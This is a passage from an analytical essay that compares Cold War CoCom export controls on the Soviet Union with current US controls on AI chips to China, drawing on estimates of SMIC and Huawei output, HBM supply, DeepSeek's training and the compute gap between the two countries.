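| Maurice Mountain | Electronics | 1978 | 2–5 years |
| Defense Department | Microelectronics | Mid-1980s | 4–6 years |
| CIA | Semiconductor industry | 1986 | 8–9 years |

Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export control effort, thought that controls accounted for part of the lead of two to five years.

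These estimates are hard to reconcile. Mountain's estimate of the lead is less than half the Defense Department's for a few years earlier, and the CIA's is well above the department's for about the same time. The officials may have been measuring different things. A laboratory can often make a few good chips years before a factory can make them by the million, so a country can be five years behind by one measure and nine by the other. The Defense Department also wanted stricter controls, and a rapidly shrinking lead supported its case.

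The department based its two figures on the Farewell documents and attributed the change to Soviet acquisition of Western technology. If the American lead shrank from about 11 years to about 5 in a decade, Soviet microelectronics covered roughly 16 years of American progress in 10. This is good evidence that Western technology was useful to the Soviet Union, and so that the West could gain by withholding it. But it reflects only the technology that got past the controls, and estimating CoCom's effect would require knowing what the Soviet Union wanted and could not get.

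CIA analysts were more doubtful. In a 1986 report, they found that the Soviet Union had narrowed the gap in semiconductors by importing Western technology, but they called export controls only "possibly" a cause of the remaining gap and blamed poor Soviet production and management more. James Noren, a CIA economist, later described the agency as "consistently bearish" on controls. The United States often failed to get other suppliers to join, and the Soviet Union could usually find a substitute in its own bloc. In 1979 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported that most observers thought Western technology had helped the Soviet military but disagreed on how much.

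Merton suggests that the best indirect evidence that the controls worked may be how hard the Soviet Union lobbied against them. Governments seldom campaign against restrictions that do them no harm. Still, Soviet officials would have had reason to complain about paying smugglers' prices even if their engineers ended up with the same equipment.

*Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* (Marks 2023) argues that controls were critical to the Western victory in the Cold War, and notes that visitors to Russia after 1989 found a society resembling the America of the early 1950s. But the Soviet Union was also backward in housing, shops and farming, which had little to do with CoCom.

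### What the Soviet economy did with Western technology

Many economists think the Soviet Union held itself back. Its factories struggled to use new technology, and knowledge rarely spread between them. The most telling examples involve goods that the West sold openly, because an embargo cannot explain why those were poorly used. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers. Years later, according to a 1975 survey that Merton cites, many of them stood unused, and 85 percent of Soviet design offices were still copying drawings by hand on tracing paper. British exporters of chemical equipment had to rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it told workers how many times to turn it, in which direction, and to use both hands.

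The economist Morris Bornstein concluded in 1985 that imported technology had raised Soviet productivity only modestly. Soviet managers had little incentive to adopt better processes. A manager who tried one risked missing the planners' quota and gained little if it worked, whereas a Western company could use it to take customers from its competitors. New equipment also needed new parts and materials, and a factory could not simply find another supplier.

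Soviet organisations competed with each other for smuggled goods. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes a truck factory, arms plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. Ministries sent identical requests through several intelligence services at once. The historian Chris Miller argues that copying kept the Soviet Union behind in semiconductors, because by the time its engineers had reproduced a Western production line, Western companies had moved on to a better one.

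This explanation fits the civilian economy better than the armed forces. The Soviet military had first claim on money, equipment and talented engineers, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes it as reasonably capable of innovation. CoCom mainly aimed to restrain the military, so bad management of photocopiers is weak evidence about whether CoCom succeeded.

Poor absorption and export controls can also make each other worse. A factory that has smuggled in a machine usually cannot ask the manufacturer to train its staff or fix a fault. The Bucy task force wanted to withhold this kind of help. Hanson's "probably" therefore seems about right. The controls plausibly delayed the Soviet military by some years in some technologies, but nobody has separated that delay from the delay caused by the Soviet economic system.

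Chinese companies are far better at absorbing technology than Soviet ones were. They account for about 80 percent of the world's solar cell exports and supply about 80 percent of its lithium-ion batteries, and they built the solar industry partly on Australian research and Californian money. Lind and Mastanduno treat this as a reason to expect chip controls to fail. It also makes the effect of the controls easier to see, because bad management is a less likely explanation when such a capable country remains far behind. But China was already behind in advanced chips before 2018, so the controls cannot account for the whole gap.

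### Chinese factories

The Chinese foundry SMIC still makes its best chips without EUV lithography. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's most advanced process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC to keep this roughly twofold advantage until 2030, because SMIC can only print finer patterns by exposing each layer more times, which is slow and wastes more chips. Lind and Mastanduno credit SMIC with 5-nanometre chips, whereas most analysts call the same family of processes 7-nanometre class. These names are partly marketing, so transistor density is a better way to compare processes.

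SMIC is still improving. Lee (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that engineers who took apart Huawei's latest phone processor found its transistors more densely packed than before, though the chip was still much less efficient than foreign rivals.

SMIC is also doing very good business. In the second quarter of 2026, it used 93.7 percent of its capacity, and its revenue was 36.1 percent higher than a year earlier (James (2026), *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). In the third quarter, its revenue reached $3.19 billion, 90.8 percent of it from China (Ma (2026), *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). The controls probably helped, since Chinese chip designers have few other foundries to turn to. But SMIC also sells many simple chips, such as those that regulate power, so its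 revenue is a poor guide to how many AI chips it can make.

Analysts disagree about what limits that number. Liang and Li (2026) think it is factory space in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*. But SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It calculated that Huawei needed at most 20,000 to make millions of its Ascend AI chips. Both could be right if Huawei gets the wafers it needs and smaller designers have to compete for the rest.

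For Huawei, the tighter limit is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects the company to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and breaks the total down by the memory inside them:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

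Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of it in 2026. On that estimate, the restriction will have taken about two years to limit Chinese chip production, so Huawei's output in 2025 made it look like a failure too early. Huawei's leading chip that year also contained processors made by TSMC, so the figure of 800,000 overstates what Chinese factories could make by themselves.

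China's largest memory manufacturer, CXMT, is expanding quickly. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and that by 2028 it will have 11 times as much. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives the total gap for Ascend chips with Chinese HBM:

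2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

In this forecast, China catches up rapidly in memory but loses much of the benefit because Nvidia's processors improve faster. Forecasts like this can be too high or too low. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei said its next chip would be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

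China's makers of chipmaking machines have furthest to go in lithography. Huawei has invested in a research centre with 30,000 employees, many of whom used to work for ASML and the American toolmakers Applied Materials and Lam Research. The latest phase of the Chinese government's $50 billion chip fund is meant to bring Chinese lithography machines and design software up to the world standard. Despite these efforts, Epoch AI thinks that Chinese machines able to replace the advanced foreign ones are unlikely to appear until after 2030. If so, China will have gone more than a decade without a replacement for the EUV machines it has been refused since 2019.

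### Chips and total compute

Epoch AI compares individual chips and expresses the gap in years, as the old estimates did for the Soviet Union. The Ascend 950, Huawei's best chip of 2026, has about half the processing power of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei is about four years behind and will stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. The performance gap can widen even if the lag in years stays constant, because Nvidia's chips improve so much each year. Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the arithmetic speed of the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip in 2027 to have about 17.5 times the speed of Huawei's.

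Huawei also makes fewer chips. Its 1.5 million chips for 2026 equal about 880,000 H100s in computing power, just under 4 percent of Nvidia's output, which equals 23 million H100s. The Council on Foreign Relations paper *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached similar figures even though it deliberately assumed very high Chinese production: 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

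Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent foreign chips, so domestic production is only part of China's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, but leaves out smuggled chips. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's total, including them would raise the share to about 8 percent.

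Satellite photographs provide a separate check. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, counted the rooftop cooling units at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia and used the amount of heat they could remove to work out how many chips the buildings could hold. They estimated that the chips in use had the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent chance of the true figure being between 36,000 and 141,000. The site is probably one of the largest in China, but the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

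The United States would probably lead China in AI even without controls, because American companies spend much more. *US vs China*, an online dashboard, puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures leave out public money, which matters more in China. But China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI, so they could not have matched American purchases even if Nvidia had been free to sell to them without restriction.

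The controls do restrict Chinese companies, though. Smuggling Nvidia chips is profitable because these companies can't legally buy as many as they can afford. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that the American advantage in computing power in 2027 would rise from 6 times to 12 times if the United States strictly enforced its rules on smuggling and remote access and stopped licensing the H200. If American capacity stayed the same, that would mean Chinese companies losing about half of the computing power they would otherwise have.

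Controls can also succeed by raising costs. Epoch AI calculates that a dollar spent on Nvidia's B300 buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on Huawei's best chip, assuming prices of $40,000 and $20,000 respectively. The two chips provide the same memory speed per dollar, and memory speed often matters more than arithmetic for running a finished model. Electricity adds to the cost. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that a Huawei system of 384 linked chips draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia one. China can supply this power more easily than most countries because it has so much electricity.

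### The gap between models

China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. *US vs China*, citing Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, puts the best American model only 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 points in early 2023. The two figures may come from different tests, so the size of the change is uncertain. In *China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead* (2026), the commentator Michael Parekh puts the American lead at three to six months and expects it to grow to nine. This is one observer's judgement, but even nine months is far less than Huawei's lag of three to four years in chips.

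A sevenfold gap in compute can easily coexist with a small gap between models. Under the scaling law, again with an exponent of 0.05, a developer with seven times as much compute would have only about 9 percent less error. A small gap between models is therefore weak evidence that the chip controls have failed to limit compute. It is better evidence that limiting compute holds back a rival's best model less than one would expect from the difference in chips.

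Chinese developers can also learn directly from American models through distillation, in which a developer collects many answers from a strong model and trains its own model to imitate them. This takes much less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch. Parekh lists distillation with smuggled and rented chips as one of three American sources that Chinese AI companies relied on, and reports that the US government and the American laboratories moved to cut off all three in November 2026. If distillation explains much of why Chinese models have stayed close to American ones, they should start to fall behind.

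### DeepSeek

The best-known test of the controls came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. Experts judged it about as good as leading American models, although DeepSeek had apparently used far fewer chips. Nvidia lost $600 billion in market value in one day, the largest such loss of any American company. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes The Economist as writing that DeepSeek had "laid waste to several years of American policy".

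DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3. It reported training V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for a total of about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 57 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $5.6 million. This figure leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips, so it understates what DeepSeek spent to become able to build such a model.

DeepSeek's engineers made the model efficient by designing it so that only a small part works on each word, and by writing software that kept the chips busy while they waited for data from each other. A shortage of chips gave them a good reason to do this. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that scarcity probably encouraged many of the advances in Chinese models. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies with many more chips could use them too.

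R1 is much weaker evidence that China can do without American chips. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until BIS revised its chip rule in late 2023. Chinese companies ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia chips for 2023 and 2024. Apart from its slower links, the H800 was as powerful as the best chip American companies had at the time. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes an expert who thought a Chinese firm might need 3,000 H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s. That estimate seems too high, because the H100's links are 2.25 times as fast, so 2,250 H800s would be enough even if training speed depended entirely on the links.

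DeepSeek's success in January 2025 is therefore stronger evidence that the 2022 limit was badly chosen than that a stricter one could not work. DeepSeek's attempt to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips was a better test of whether it could do without Nvidia. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help. The company then went back to using Nvidia's chips.

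By April 2026 Huawei's chips had a larger role. DeepSeek said it had optimised its V4 model for them, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used them for some of the training. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, points out that "training" covers several stages. The first, in which a model learns from trillions of words and word fragments, needs by far the most compute, and Huawei did not specify whether its chips had handled that stage or a later one.

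### What the controls cost the companies

Economists can study the effect on American suppliers more rigorously by comparing companies that lost Chinese customers with companies that did not. In a 2024 staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Matteo Crosignani and three co-authors made this comparison for American firms whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers became more likely to stop dealing with Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover. Their share prices did worse than expected, which reduced their combined market value by $130 billion, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. The economists found no evidence that the firms replaced these customers at home or in friendly countries.

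That is a substantial cost, although share prices reflect what investors expect, and some of the losses may never have happened. The study also covers only one side of Schelling's test, because it does not measure how much the Chinese customers lost.

Nvidia's position in China has changed more than any other supplier's. Before the controls, it had 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Tom's Hardware puts its 2026 share at zero, a figure that small deliveries of H200s barely change. The site also cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers would take about half of the market for high-end AI chips that year. Beijing is partly responsible because it discouraged companies from buying the chips that Washington still allowed.

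People who warn about where this can lead usually cite satellites. Congress tightened controls in 1999, and by Merton's figures the American share of the commercial satellite market fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. That fall is much steeper than the one in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, so the two must be measuring different things, and Merton's period starts four years before the law. The American share later recovered to about 50 percent, largely because of policies to support commercial space companies.

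The gains to Chinese chip companies are even harder to attribute. SMIC's profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 123.4 percent higher than a year earlier, but the controls, Chinese subsidies and a worldwide boom in AI were all raising demand. Comparing SMIC before and after 2022 would attribute the combined effect of all three to the controls.

### A lasting lead or a shrinking one

Lind and Mastanduno expect the controls to weaken, and draw three lessons from CoCom. First, governments keep adding to the list of restricted goods, which weakens the controls. Second, the target finds ways around the restrictions, and China is better than the Soviet Union was at both obtaining technology and using it. Third, allies quarrel over the controls, and they have more to lose from cutting trade with China than they did with the Soviet bloc. They also suggest that scarcity may speed up Chinese innovation.

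CFR and Epoch AI think the American lead is holding or growing. In their view, the controls on chipmaking equipment keep SMIC from making better chips, and Huawei cannot make up for weaker chips by producing more of them.

The prediction that the controls will erode does not fit the hardware figures very well. China's share of the world's AI computing power has decreased, and the gap between the best Chinese and American chips is growing. After years of heavy spending, Huawei still relies on foreign memory for about a third of its output. BIS has also tightened American rules in some respects since 2022 by closing one gap after another. Lind and Mastanduno can fairly reply that CoCom took decades to wear down, but that also means the evidence so far cannot confirm their forecast. The claim that controls speed up Chinese innovation has a further weakness, because China set up its national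 chip fund in 2014, years before the United States restricted advanced chips.

Chinese companies have a seventh as much compute as American companies, but their models are only months behind. That is hard to explain if compute matters as much as people who think the American lead is secure suppose. Distillation and rented chips may explain the small gap, and both are now harder for Chinese companies to use, so the next year or two will help show how much they mattered. Another difficulty for the view that the lead is secure is that Chinese companies have taken over so much of their home market with chips that are supposedly four years out of date, since this suggests older chips are good enough for many purposes.

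How far the controls hold China back depends largely on how quickly Chinese chip factories improve. In Rhodium Group's scenario of strict enforcement, the United States has 17 times as much computing power as Chinese firms in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly, and 5 times as much if it grows quickly. If Washington instead lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, those figures fall to 5 and 3. Strict enforcement therefore makes much more difference if Chinese production grows slowly.

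The two camps also disagree about how long a lead must last to be worth having. Rhodium Group traces this disagreement to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Some people, including Anthropic's leaders, think AI systems may soon be able to develop their successors without human help, and that the first to build such systems could gain a decisive lead. Delaying China by two or three years might then be enough, even if it later caught up in chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang expects more gradual progress, which would make a temporary lead much less valuable and the customers Nvidia loses in the meantime more important.
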